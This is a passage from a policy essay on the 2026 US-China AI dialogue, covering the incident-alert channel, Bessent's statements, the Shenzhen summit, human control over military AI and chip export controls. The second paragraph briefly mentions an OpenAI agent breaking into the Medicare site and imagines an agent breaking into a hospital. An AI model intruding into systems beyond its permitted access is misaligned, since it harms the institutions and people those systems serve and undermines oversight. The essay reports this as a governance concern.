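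The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are almost the same. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", and puts the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. Neither defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

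These gaps matter more than they might in a trade deal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's broke into the Medicare site, Washington would first have to hear about it from the company and then decide whether it was serious enough to report. Warning China would also mean admitting that an American agent was responsible. Each government has accused the other of threatening its security through AI, so an official might well prefer to wait for more evidence.

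*Before the first AI crisis*, a 2026 commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy from the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The record of their military contacts supports this. In August 2022, China suspended military and climate talks because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. A dispute unrelated to AI may likewise stop the two governments from talking during an AI crisis.

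The AI dialogue faces the same danger. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who run the trade talks, led it in September, and officials were preparing the next round within the trade mechanism, according to *China-US AI Dialogue Opens* (2026, in Chinese), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders and a regular timetable, but it also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

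### What Bessent promised and what Shenzhen delivered

On 10 November, Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and he confirmed that they would have a direct channel for serious incidents. He also said that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

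Exchanging testing methods with China would be new, because China is not a member of the network of AI safety institutes, which already exchanges them. Shared methods would also help build the kind of treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed, which requires each country to trust the other's test results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China reported promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but there was no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump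 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Only the American side made this claim, and VOA found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later in the interview of "no major military operation". A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

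An earlier understanding was narrower but firmer. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. If Bessent's version is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding extended the principle much further, but it is an oral agreement between two presidents, one of whom has two years left in office.

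Cooperation and rivalry advanced together throughout the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Cooperation | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| September | first AI dialogue; incident channel agreed | Trump reluctant to add guardrails, to keep the American lead |
| 2–3 November | military working group on crisis communications meets in Washington | |
| 16 November | | US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
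| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | China has threatened countermeasures earlier that week |
| 27 November | date set for the next AI dialogue | |
| 4 December | | China warns of a "technological iron curtain" |

### After Shenzhen

United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, but neither government appears to have published any outcome by early December. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) argued in *The China-US AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next* (in Chinese), an opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the two countries should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries would then move from warning each other about accidents to preventing them, and towards the kind of limit that, according to the rivalry argument, they will never accept.

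Other contacts have continued. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said on 1 December that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China, not its strangulation, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Military officials from both countries met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. They have also been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreement among American officials has slowed progress.

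Despite their rivalry, the United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have agreed to nothing that would slow either country's developers. American controls on chip exports have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, and Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips. If that succeeds, the controls will lose some of their force, and so will any proposal to govern AI by offering or withholding American chips.

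A pact between the United States and China would come closer than any other arrangement to covering the frontier, since the two have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Other countries would be reluctant to accept it. The incident channel connects Washington and Beijing, so a country like Australia or Barbados would learn of an accident only if one of them passed on the warning. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Australia, Brazil, India and Indonesia will also have seats.
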